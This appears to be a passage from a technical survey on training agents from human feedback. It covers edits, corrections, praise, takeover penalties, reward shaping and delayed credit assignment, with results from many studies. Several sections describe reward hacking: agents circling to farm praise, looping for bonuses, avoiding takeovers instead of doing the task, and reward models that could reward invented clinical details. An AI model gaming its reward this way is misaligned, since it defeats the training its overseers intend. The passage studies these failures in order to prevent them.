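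Corrections may also depend on the person's standards. In a study with 60 participants, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that people were more sensitive to poor behaviour by a highly competent robot. A push may therefore indicate a smaller mistake when the robot is more competent, and a fixed update rule does not account for this difference.

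### From chosen features to deep networks

A reward model can't represent a preference about a feature it lacks, whatever weights it gives the others. If someone pushes the arm away from a vase and the robot has no feature for vases, it will attribute the push to whatever else changed, such as the height of the cup. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, explain that keeping track of uncertainty isn't enough, because the robot still assumes that one of its possible objectives is right. They propose that it learn less from corrections that its features explain poorly.

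A neural network can learn its own features instead. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train a reward model from scratch by treating the person's correction as better than similar alternatives. One correction yields many comparisons, but the robot has to assume that the person would have rejected all of the alternatives.

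Deep reinforcement learning from comparisons goes back to a method Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. A person compares pairs of short stretches of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns a reward from those choices, and the agent trains to maximise it while the comparisons continue. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the underlying idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. They also see practical benefits in separating the reward model from the policy, because the agent can learn from attempts nobody has judged and engineers can test the reward model on its own.

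In that method, the agent produces both options. When an expert corrects the agent, one option is partly human work. A reward model trained on corrections could therefore learn to reward signs of human authorship instead of quality.

### Rewards from edited text

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trains a reward model on paragraphs drafted by language models and edited by expert writers. The dataset has 1,282 pairs, with quality scores from 1 to 10 for the text before and after editing. The paper uses 1,000 of these pairs to train a fairly small network both to choose the better of two paragraphs and to predict the scores. The scores supply a fixed zero point, which comparisons lack.

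The reward model averaged 74 percent accuracy on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five collections, compared with 73 percent after training on the scores alone and 68 percent after training on the comparisons alone. Its accuracy varied widely between collections. In one that paired human with AI-written text, it was almost always right, but so was a program designed only to detect AI writing. When humans had written both texts, the reward model was right 67 percent of the time and the detector 47 percent, so the reward model had learned more than how to detect AI writing. On crowdsourced votes between AI answers, its accuracy was 51 percent, about the same as guessing.

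Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the scores to select text. A language model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers ranked this version against a random edited version and the first draft. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the first draft. When the scores of two texts differed by at most half a point, an individual writer agreed with the reward model 55 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 80 percent when the gap was more than three points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 3 would imply 95 percent agreement, so points on the 1-to-10 scale are not interchangeable with Bradley-Terry rewards. Choosing among 20 candidates is also an easier test of the reward model than training a policy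 on its scores, since a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

The amount of editing can itself serve as a reward. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) defines the cost of a draft as the number of insertions, deletions and replacements the user makes, divided by the draft's length. If a user replaces 30 words in a 100-word email, the cost is 0.3 and the reward is −0.3. The reward has a natural zero point, which is a draft the user leaves unchanged.

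The same edit can also be a text to imitate or the winner of a comparison, and Misra and colleagues tested both. For the comparisons they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy without a separate reward model. It sets the reward for a text to

β × log(probability under the new policy / probability under the original policy)

where β is a fixed scaling factor. Making the edited version more likely relative to the draft therefore raises its reward relative to the draft's.

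A language model simulated a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a brief style. For training, it edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, applying all or only some of these preferences each time. In the tests, it always applied all of them.

| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
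| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and comparisons together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The numbers are average editing costs over 200 test requests, so lower is better. Imitating partial edits of summaries barely helped, because the edited text was still far from what the user wanted. DPO learns from comparisons, which only require the edit to be an improvement, and it did better than imitation with partial edits on both tasks. But with full edits of summaries, DPO did worse than no training.

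Combining the two losses worked far better on summaries. This may be because the comparison loss again depends only on a difference, so it can fall while both versions become less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls faster. The imitation loss prevents this by keeping the edited version likely. But on emails with partial edits, the combination was no better than the untrained model.

Misra and colleagues used the editing cost to choose between trained policies during the tests. They did not use it to train a policy by reinforcement learning, because they found this hard to implement. An algorithm tried each policy on new requests and increasingly selected the one whose drafts needed the least editing. The algorithm never had the lowest editing cost of any method, but it stayed reasonably close to the best one in every setting.

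Real users may edit less than they should. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that when people were asked to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, their edits were much rarer and smaller than expected. A cost of 0 may therefore mean that the draft was good, or only that the user accepted it.

### Edits the model could not have predicted

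Editors may also use information that the model didn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 patient encounters for which clinicians had edited clinical notes drafted by an AI product. It estimates that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a clinician might add a laboratory result that was missing from the input. A reward model trained to prefer the edited note may then reward any note with a plausible laboratory result, including an invented one.

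Jeong and colleagues studied this using imitation instead of a reward model. They had a language model edit AI-drafted hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written about the same patients, then trained three smaller models on the edited summaries. After training, the models' summaries covered more of the clinicians' content but also contained more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

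Jeong and colleagues then used a language model to find the unsupported edits, and undid them before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of ten hospital stays from before and after training. When the models trained on unfiltered edits, the earlier summaries were better supported by the patient records in eight cases. After training on filtered edits, the new summaries were at least as well supported in nine. The filter agreed with clinicians on only about 78 percent of the edits to one model's drafts. Removing unsupported edits should help a reward model too, but they did not test this.

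Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose sorting corrections by their cause when doctors override an AI system's treatment recommendations. If a doctor has private information about the patient, engineers should add that kind of information to the system's input. Only a genuine disagreement about treatment should change the reward. A doctor may also reject a good recommendation because they lack the experience to carry it out. For such cases, Singh and colleagues add a factor to the Bradley-Terry formula:

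P(doctor's choice preferred) = σ(β × [R(doctor's choice) − R(recommendation)])

The factor β grows with the doctor's skill in that area. For a reward difference of 2, β = 1 gives the usual 88 percent chance of choosing the better action, while β = 0.25 gives only 62 percent. Because less skilled doctors are modelled as choosing less reliably, their overrides have less influence on the reward. Singh and colleagues have not yet published results, and the system would first have to estimate each doctor's skill.

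### Correcting the reward itself

An expert can also correct the numbers directly. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, trained an agent to set the power output and voltage of generators in two simulated grids. The ordinary reward covers generation costs and violations of physical limits. Grid operators also follow rules that are easier to state in words than in formulas, so a language model reads those rules, examines the result of the agent's action and gives it a score Φ. The agent receives

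r = β × r_env + α × Φ

where r_env is the ordinary reward, and α and β are fixed weights. To limit the number of queries, the language model gives a new score only every K steps, and the steps in between reuse the last one. With K = 10, a single wrong score would affect ten rewards.

The system asks an expert to review recent steps when physical violations are severe or frequent, when scores stay low, or when a score doesn't match the physical outcome. The expert can replace the current score or revise the instructions for later scoring. For example, if both weights are 1, the ordinary reward is −0.6 and the language model gives a dangerous action +0.4, the agent receives −0.2. If the expert changes the score to −0.8, the agent receives −1.4 instead. Revising the instructions has a wider effect because it can prevent the same misjudgement in future.

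| Grid | Training reward | Share of limits violated | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes | Ordinary reward only | 7.4% | 577 |
| | With language-model scores | 4.3% | 555 |
| | With scores and expert review | 2.5% | 613 |
| 118 nodes | Ordinary reward only | 9.6% | 212,000 |
| | With language-model scores | 9.3% | 142,000 |
| | With scores and expert review | 8.3% | 178,000 |

Expert review gave the fewest violations on both grids, but operating costs were higher than with the language model's scores alone. On the larger grid, the improvements were small and more than 8 percent of the limits were still violated. Tu and colleagues trained with one random seed and tested on ten simulated days, so another training run might change the smaller differences. They also don't report how often the expert stepped in, which makes it hard to judge whether the gain was worth the effort.

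The expert's changes apply to the current score and later ones, so earlier steps keep their old rewards in the replay buffer. The triggers for expert review are another weakness. Two of the three rely on physical measurements, but Tu and colleagues added the language model partly to judge rules that such measurements don't capture. If the language model wrongly gives a high score to an action that breaks one of those rules without violating a physical limit, the expert may never see the mistake.

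## Balancing human signals against the task reward

When a training system adds a human signal to a task reward, the agent maximises the total:

r = r_task + w × h

Here h is the human signal, such as −1 before a takeover or +1 for praise, and w is its weight. The critic trains only on the sum, so if the agent can get more reward from the human signal than from the task, it learns to collect the signal.

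The outcome depends partly on the human signal's sign and duration. Steady bonuses favour long attempts and steady penalties favour short ones, as can also happen when a reward model's arbitrary zero point makes its rewards mostly positive or mostly negative. The total effect of a lasting signal depends on the discount factor, γ. A bonus of 0.05 per step that continues forever adds up to 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and 5 at γ = 0.99.

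Size matters relative to the task reward. Suppose that success earns R, that a takeover costs c and leaves the robot with no other reward, and that nobody takes over from a robot that stands still. Without discounting, a robot that succeeds unaided with probability p expects pR − (1 − p)c from trying and 0 from doing nothing, so trying pays only if

p > c / (R + c)

If each attempt ends in either success (+1) or a human takeover (−1), the robot must succeed more than half the time for trying to be better than not trying. If success is worth +10, a success rate of about 9 percent is enough.

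### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the theorem that Wu and colleagues relied on for their takeover penalty. The best policy stays the same if the extra reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ is the potential. The agent receives a reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that reward when it returns.

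Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate this with a bicycle on a short row of positions. Each step costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back costs 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. If the engineer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back costs 4. Going forward and back then costs 2, as it did without the extra reward.

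The first version resembles a real failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The proof begins with the equation that the best policy's values satisfy, Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), averaged over the possible next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

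Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

This is the same equation for a task with the reward r + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The extra reward therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). If two actions are worth 5 and 4 and Φ(s) is 3, they are now worth 2 and 1, and the first is still better. In tasks without discounting, this relation holds only if the potential is 0 at the end of an attempt.

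Klassen notes that the relation holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. The ideal potential would be the optimal policy's value in each state, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn, but engineers can only approximate it. In a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, a reasonable estimate is the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

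*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other form of added reward may cause a policy that does worse on the original task to earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about that task.

### Why praise and takeover penalties lack this form

Without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to 0 over any loop that brings the agent back to the same state. Praise usually doesn't, because a trainer who gives +1 for each of three good moves would have to take back 3 points as the agent returned to where it started, and people don't keep track of this. A potential depends only on the state, but praise also depends on the action and on the trainer's current standards, as MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment showed.

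A takeover penalty fails the same test because, as with Wu and colleagues' penalty, the robot gets no offsetting reward when the expert brings it back to safety. The penalty can therefore change which policy is best. Suppose that a fast insertion has an average return of 9 and a slow one 8.5, but the fast one alarms the supervisor into taking over in one attempt out of five. A takeover penalty of 5 lowers the fast insertion's average return to 8, so the robot learns the slow one.

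Whether this is a fault depends on why the supervisor steps in. The penalty has slowed the robot needlessly if the fast insertion is harmless, but if it scratches the socket and the task reward doesn't account for scratches, the robot has learned what the supervisor wanted. The theorem assumes the task reward fully describes the goal, which it often doesn't. In one *Res-HIL* task, a robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first. HIL-SERL's robot always got the lid in, but in 16 percent of trials it broke this rule, for example by pushing the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. If such a shortcut earns the task reward, a potential-based signal cannot make the robot stop using it.

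### Circling for praise

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes what happens when an agent treats a trainer's praise as an ordinary reward. It starts from the observation that people praise more than they punish. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 70 percent of the trainers' signals were positive, and 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals even in the first quarter of the session, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone found the same pattern in data from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on two tasks. All but one gave more praise than criticism, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight trainers praised more than they criticised even though their Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

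In most tasks, an agent can return to a state it has already visited, for example by walking in a circle. If praise outweighs criticism along the way, each loop increases the agent's total reward. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. Reaching the goal ends the attempt and the praise, so an agent that looks far enough ahead avoids the goal.

Suppose that the agent receives 0.2 a step on average while circling and that finishing earns 10. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth

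0.2 + 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.99² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

which is twice the reward for finishing. With γ = 0.9 it is worth only 2, and the agent finishes. The two options are equal at γ = 0.98. If the agent also receives 0.2 a step on its way to the goal, this comparison is the same from any distance. If it receives nothing on the way, circling wins even at γ = 0.9 once the goal is more than 15 steps away. With γ = 1, circling has infinite value, and no reward for finishing can compete.

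Knox and Stone first tested this on mountain car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents on reward models fitted to the feedback of 19 people, using discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, the agents failed to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result, on all 19 models, and with γ = 0.99 they failed on 18. These agents still collected more predicted praise than agents with short horizons, which did reach the top. Many of the agents with γ = 1 performed well early in training but got worse as they learned. However, the 19 people had trained agents that considered only the immediate signal, and might have praised a more far-sighted agent differently.

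A second experiment removed this mismatch. In it, 42 online workers each trained an agent live to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The algorithm, VI-TAMER, fits a reward model to the trainer's signals and recalculates the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so the agent closely follows the best policy for the current model. Each agent had one of five discount factors (γ). Performance got worse as γ rose, and after training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

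The trainers partly adapted their feedback to the discount factor γ. With γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than criticism, but with γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more criticism. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, half of the trainers who gave more criticism than praise left a positive circuit somewhere in the grid.

### Turning the goal into a new start

Knox and Stone then made the agent experience its return to the start after reaching the goal as one more step in an endless task. A critic's target for the step that reaches the goal would change from y = r to y = r + γ × (value of the start). In the example with γ = 0.99, reaching the goal is now worth at least 10 + 0.99 × 20 = 29.8, compared with 20 for circling. Adding the same amount to every reward no longer changes the best policy, because no policy can make an endless task longer or shorter.

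With 107 new participants, the effect of the discount factor largely disappeared. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The differences between the discount factors below 1 were not statistically significant.

Looking further ahead, rather than considering only immediate praise, can also help an agent learn where the goal is and not only one route to it. When the experimenters blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of the 14 successful agents with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower discount factor.

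The solution depends on recalculating the value of every state, which is possible with 30 cells but not with camera images. Knox and Stone therefore tested a version that mainly updated the cells within easy reach of the agent. This version took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the full version. Praise had raised the values of familiar cells, while unvisited cells kept their starting value of 0, so the agent stayed in familiar cells. Making the task endless did not clearly help this version. A deep network that trains on a replay buffer has a similar problem, since the buffer contains only states the agent has visited.

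On mountain car, where the algorithm was limited in a similar way, endless tasks gave better results at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance was still poor above 0.9.

Knox and Stone also added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. Making every reward negative is a simple way to avoid positive circuits, but it would fail here because the agent would go straight to the pit to stop losing reward. The full version with an endless task again did best. When attempts ended at the goal or the pit, the limited version reached the goal more reliably than the full one, probably because it optimised the flawed reward less well and so was worse at finding circuits.

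### Adding praise to a game score

Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, combined human labels with a task reward in an early deep-learning system. The name stands for Feedback-based REward SHaping. An operator watches recorded play, slowed down if necessary, and labels actions and situations as good or bad. They can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and the agent receives

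r = r_game + 0.2 × r_action + 0.1 × r_state

r_action is 1 if the agent takes the action the network considers best, and r_state is 1 if the next situation looks good. Otherwise they are 0. The network has ten outputs for actions and ten for situations, each trained on a different sample of the labels, and the system ignores a prediction when they disagree too much.

A "bad" label affects what the network predicts but never produces a negative reward, so the human contribution is always a bonus. This can encourage the agent to repeat a loop of actions that collects bonuses. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.3 at every step forever would be worth 30, while the system clips each game reward to at most 1. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the agent could get stuck in a cycle early in training, when labels were scarce. They added a penalty that offsets the bonus whenever the screen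 has barely changed since the last step. The penalty discourages standing still but not longer loops in which the screen keeps changing. They note that potential-based rewards would solve the problem but leave this for future work.

The FRESH experiments used two Atari games with late rewards. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins arrive only after the next turn, and in Skiing, the player learns only at the end how many gates counted. The operator first labelled random play, giving 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, and then reviewed new play every 30 games.

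In Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points over five runs, about 21 percent more than a human expert. The best standard deep reinforcement learning method scored about 70. However, Deep TAMER had reached about 180 without using the game score, so the game score probably added little. Skiing provides better evidence for combining human feedback with the game score, because FRESH matched the human expert there and beat a policy that simply followed the feedback network's advice.

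The operator gave about five "bad" labels for every "good" one, the opposite of the bias toward praise that Knox and Stone found. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but judging recordings of random play is unlike encouraging a learner live. So engineers can't assume that praise will outnumber criticism in every interface.

### Reward scales in recent systems

Few robotics papers publish all their reward values. The table compares two systems from 2026 with RLIF and with Wu and colleagues' simulated cars.

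| System | Success | Failure | Takeover | Other rewards | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | +10 | −10 for a crash | −10 | Small adjustments for speed or steering | 0.95 |
| RLIF | None | None | −1 | None | 0.99 |
| GAINS (Zhang and colleagues) | +10 | −1 for a safety violation, in simulation | −1 | −0.05 per step on real robots, −0.05 per gripper change | 0.97 |
| *Res-HIL* | +10 | −2 | −0.05, −0.03 and −0.018 for the last three steps before it | None | 0.97 |

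Three of the systems give a reward of 10 for success, but their largest penalty for a single step before or at a takeover ranges from 0.05 to 10. Res-HIL also penalises only the first two takeovers in an attempt, so the total penalty cannot exceed 0.196, or 2 percent of the reward for success. The stated reason is to keep penalties from dominating the success reward when takeovers are frequent. GAINS has no such limit. In simulation, it allows 5 to 15 takeovers per attempt, depending on the task, so the penalties can add up to more than the reward for success.

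Discounting makes the difference larger. With γ = 0.97, a success 76 steps away is worth less than 1, so if an agent using GAINS's reward values must choose between avoiding a takeover now and succeeding that much later, avoiding the takeover gives the higher return. With Res-HIL's largest penalty, this happens only when success is at least about 174 steps, or 25 seconds, away, and its robots typically finished in less than 9 seconds.

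The small penalty for each step also matters. On GAINS's real robots, standing still forever incurs a total discounted penalty of 0.05 / 0.03 = 1.67, which is more than the penalty for one takeover. In simulation there is no step penalty, so standing still is not penalized.

Zhang and colleagues keep the success reward, and their tests support this choice. On a cabinet-opening task, RLIF with its original rewards performed about as well as a version that also received success rewards and safety penalties for the first 3,000 steps. Its performance then dropped rapidly, which they attribute to the agent learning mainly to avoid takeovers.

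The critic's loss function can weaken the effect of a large task reward. The Huber loss, a common choice, squares small errors but grows linearly once the error exceeds a threshold. With the usual threshold of 1, an error of 10 changes the critic's estimate no more than an error of 1, so an unexpected success has no more effect on a single update than an unexpected takeover. Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold to 10 to match the success reward. Without this change, the success rate on a box-arranging task fell by 31 percent, although the robot committed fewer safety violations.

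Even Res-HIL's small penalty seems to help. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full system reached 100 percent success in 8 minutes. Without the reward shaping, it reached 92 percent and had not settled after 30 minutes. This test compares the penalty with no penalty, so it doesn't show whether a penalty of 0.05 works better than one of 0.5.

### Keeping the signal in proportion

Shortening the agent's horizon is the simplest remedy for positive circuits. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that earlier systems trained on human signals had mostly used discount factors (γ) of 0.9 or less. One used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13 percent of its value. A short horizon also shrinks the value of distant task rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for a success 50 steps away is worth only 0.05. The trainer then has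 to guide the agent through nearly every step, which is possible with frequent praise but not with occasional takeovers.

A cap like Res-HIL's preserves the long horizon and would also work for praise. If the agent could receive no more than 5 points of praise per attempt, finishing for 10 points would always be worth more than circling. But signals beyond the cap don't affect the reward, so a third mistake in the same attempt goes unpenalised. The reward for an action also depends on how many signals came before it, so the critic cannot predict it unless the state includes a count of them.

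Another option is to fade the human signal out. At γ = 0.99, reducing the praise from 0.2 to 0.1 a step lowers the value of circling to 10, and any further reduction makes finishing the better choice. Once the weight reaches 0, only the task reward remains. But the replay buffer still contains rewards calculated with the old weight, so the system has to recalculate them. If the signal fades before the agent has found the task reward, it loses its guidance too early.

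Takeover penalties and Q-OIL's bonus for expert-controlled steps become rarer as the robot improves, so they fade without a schedule. A network that predicts praise, as in FRESH, can instead keep rewarding the agent long after the trainer has left. Xiao and colleagues considered reducing the weight of this predicted reward over time but found that constant weights worked well in their two games.

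Ratings of situations could also serve as a potential. If Φ is 1 in situations the expert calls good and 0 elsewhere, then at γ = 0.99 entering a good situation adds 0.99 to the reward, leaving it subtracts 1, and staying there subtracts 0.01 per step, so the agent can't gain extra reward by going in loops. However, this potential uses only ratings of situations, and FRESH's agent scored poorly in Bowling when it received only those. Labels on actions alone worked almost as well as both kinds together. The theorem also guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that the agent finds it sooner.

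The safest approach is to leave the task reward unchanged and use the human signal only to influence which actions the agent tries. Griffith and colleagues' Advise does this by combining the trainer's labels with the agent's own estimates when it chooses an action. HIL-SERL uses human takeovers to lead the robot to successes it would not have found alone. In both cases, the agent's value estimates come only from the task reward, so praise cannot raise the estimated value of circling. The agent still needs to reach the task reward often enough to learn from it, and its value estimates won't reflect preferences that the task reward omits, such as not scratching the socket.

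## Assigning a late correction to earlier actions

After choosing the size of a penalty or reward, engineers still have to decide which of the agent's actions it should affect. Takeovers make this difficult because the expert usually reacts some time after the mistake, so the steps just before the takeover may not be at fault. Also, if the expert then completes the task, the reward for success propagates back through the critic, causing the critic to overvalue the mistake.

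### Why experts react late

Part of the delay is human reaction time, which MacGlashan and colleagues put at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their wheeled robot took 6 to 24 more actions before the trainer's signal arrived.

Other delays are longer and less regular. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) points out that experts get distracted and that some errors become visible only as they add up. As the agent improves, experts also start to trust it to fix small mistakes, and step in only when it fails to. This fits what Teegavarapu and colleagues found, that people respond to stalled progress, which takes time to notice.

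Late takeovers are worse training material even for an agent that only copies the expert, because they show it how to escape trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid with a simulated expert, who took over when recent errors added up to more than a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. With equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

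Asking experts to step in sooner helps only up to a point. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that if help comes too readily, the agent acts alone so rarely that it learns little about what it can and cannot do.

### How a rescue rewards the mistake

In the plug example, the robot makes its mistake at step 4, and the expert takes over from step 7. As with HIL-SERL, once the policy has learned the recovery, bootstrapping passes the value of the expert's success back to the robot's actions before the takeover. If success at step 10 gives a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the robot's action at step 6 has a value of 6.56 and the mistake at step 4 has a value of 5.31.

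A takeover penalty of 1 at step 6, as in the RLIF method of Luo and colleagues, lowers the value of the mistake at step 4 by only 0.81, to 4.50. The penalty would have to exceed 6.56, about two thirds of the reward for success, to make that value negative. A penalty that large could teach the robot to avoid takeovers instead of inserting the plug.

A mistake can correctly have a positive value, because a robot that has learned to recover can succeed after it. If the robot had chosen the right action at step 4 and finished unaided at step 7, that action would be worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the mistake would still rank below it. But if the robot hasn't tried the right action yet, the critic's estimate for that action may still be near 0. The mistake then looks far better, and the robot keeps repeating it.

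A higher discount factor makes the mistake harder to tell apart from the right action. At γ = 0.99, their values are 9.41 and 9.70, a difference of 3 percent that a noisy critic can easily get wrong.

The value is misleading if the robot can't carry out the recovery itself, because the mistake then gets credit for a success that only the expert could achieve. In the survey's example, a grasp starts to slip and a person then completes the lift. Q-OIL's two critics do not solve this problem, because they withhold only the bonus for expert-controlled steps, not the reward for success.

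### Spreading a signal over a delay window

The least precise remedy for late reactions is to assume a typical delay and spread the correction over all the steps it could refer to. Deep TAMER, the method of Warnell and colleagues, does this with praise and criticism. If a signal arrives at time t_f and a step lasted from t_s to t_e, the weight of that step in the training loss is

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t_f − t_e to t_f − t_s

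where f is the assumed distribution of the trainer's delay. Warnell and colleagues treat every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. The weight is then the length of time the step spent inside this window, divided by the window's length of 3.8 seconds.

Suppose each step of the plug example takes half a second and a trainer presses "bad" at the end of step 6. The last 0.2 seconds are too recent to count, so step 6 gets a weight of 0.3 / 3.8 = 0.08. Steps 1 to 5 each get 0.5 / 3.8 = 0.13. The mistake at step 4 receives more blame than step 6, but only as much as each of the three good steps before it.

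With enough signals, the undeserved blame averages out. Training on a weighted squared error moves the prediction for an action towards the weighted average of the signals that followed it. If a good action precedes praise seven times and criticism three times, with equal weights, its prediction ends up near +0.4, whereas a mistake precedes criticism nearly every time. Takeovers are much rarer than praise and criticism, so a few that happen to follow a good action can make its prediction too low.

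COACH, the method of MacGlashan and colleagues, first shifts each signal back by a fixed number of steps to allow for reaction time. It then applies the signal to earlier actions through an eligibility trace, a record of recent actions that fades with time. If the trace keeps 90 percent of its strength at each step, an action ten steps further back receives 35 percent of the full update. COACH keeps several traces that fade at different speeds, and the trainer can choose how far back a signal should reach.

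The assumed delay doesn't have to be exact. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that human feedback could make learning worse if the agent treated it as immediate, but that assuming a distribution of delays helped even when the real delays followed a different distribution. Poole and Lee, however, warn that a mismatch can greatly affect performance. They also note that people sometimes criticise an agent in advance, for instance just before it hits an obstacle. Deep TAMER gives no weight to steps that begin after the signal, so it applies this criticism to the approach but not to the collision.

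Zhu and colleagues tested fixed windows on takeovers by people supervising simulated cars. They used EIL, an earlier method that trains a network to tell bad states from good ones and treats the states just before a takeover as bad. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling all 30 steps as bad gave poor results, which suggests that the window also contained good steps. Labelling all steps outside the window as good also worked poorly, because mistakes made before the window then counted as good behaviour.

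Their final version of EIL labelled only steps outside the 30-step window as good. On a busy four-lane motorway, its cars still crashed or left the road in every test, compared with 85 percent of tests for HG-DAgger, which ignores the steps before a takeover. On a roundabout, EIL failed in 30 percent of tests and HG-DAgger in 36 percent. A badly placed window can therefore be worse than no window, depending on the task.

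### Smaller penalties for earlier steps

*Res-HIL* replaces the uniform window with penalties that shrink with distance from the takeover:

new reward = old reward − 0.05 × 0.6ⁱ

Here i is the number of steps before the robot's last step prior to the takeover, so that last step has i = 0. Values of 0, 1 and 2 give the penalties in the earlier table of reward scales, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. The penalties get smaller because earlier steps are less certain to have contributed to the takeover.

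In the plug example, the penalties fall on steps 6, 5 and 4, so the mistake receives the smallest one. But the critic adds them up as it carries them back:

step 6: −0.05

step 5: −0.03 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.075

step 4: −0.018 + 0.9 × (−0.075) = −0.086

The penalties now give the mistake the lowest value of any step, whereas RLIF's single penalty lowers step 6 the most. This works because the mistake happens to be the first of the three penalised steps. If the robot had made the mistake at step 2, that step would get −0.069 and look less harmful than step 4.

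The three steps that Res-HIL penalizes also cover only 0.43 seconds, because its robot acts seven times a second. That is within the range of human reaction times. ReF-HIL, the method of Luo, Wang and colleagues, corrects up to ten steps before a takeover, or one second at its robot's speed. Even one second would miss many mistakes, because Zhang and colleagues found that the moment when people would step in varied by more than three seconds.

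Res-HIL's penalties also do little to offset the value a rescue passes back to the mistake. At its discount factor of 0.97, a success worth 10 gives the mistake a value of 8.33, and the penalties subtract only 0.09. The right action, followed by an unaided success at step 7, is worth 9.13, so the penalties widen the gap from 0.80 to 0.89. This might help the critic choose between actions the robot has tried, but the mistake's value is still far above that of an untried action, which has an estimate near 0.

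Even so, the full system learned quickly. It starts from a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations, keeps that policy fixed and learns a small correction to each of its actions. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs, each tested from 50 starting positions.

| Task | Res-HIL's starting policy | Res-HIL, after 10 minutes | HIL-SERL, after 10 minutes | Res-HIL, final | HIL-SERL, final |
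|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, easy | 36% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg insertion, hard | 28% | 64% | 30% | 96% | 94% |
| Fitting a lid | 44% | 50% | 10% | 100% | 84% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 66% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

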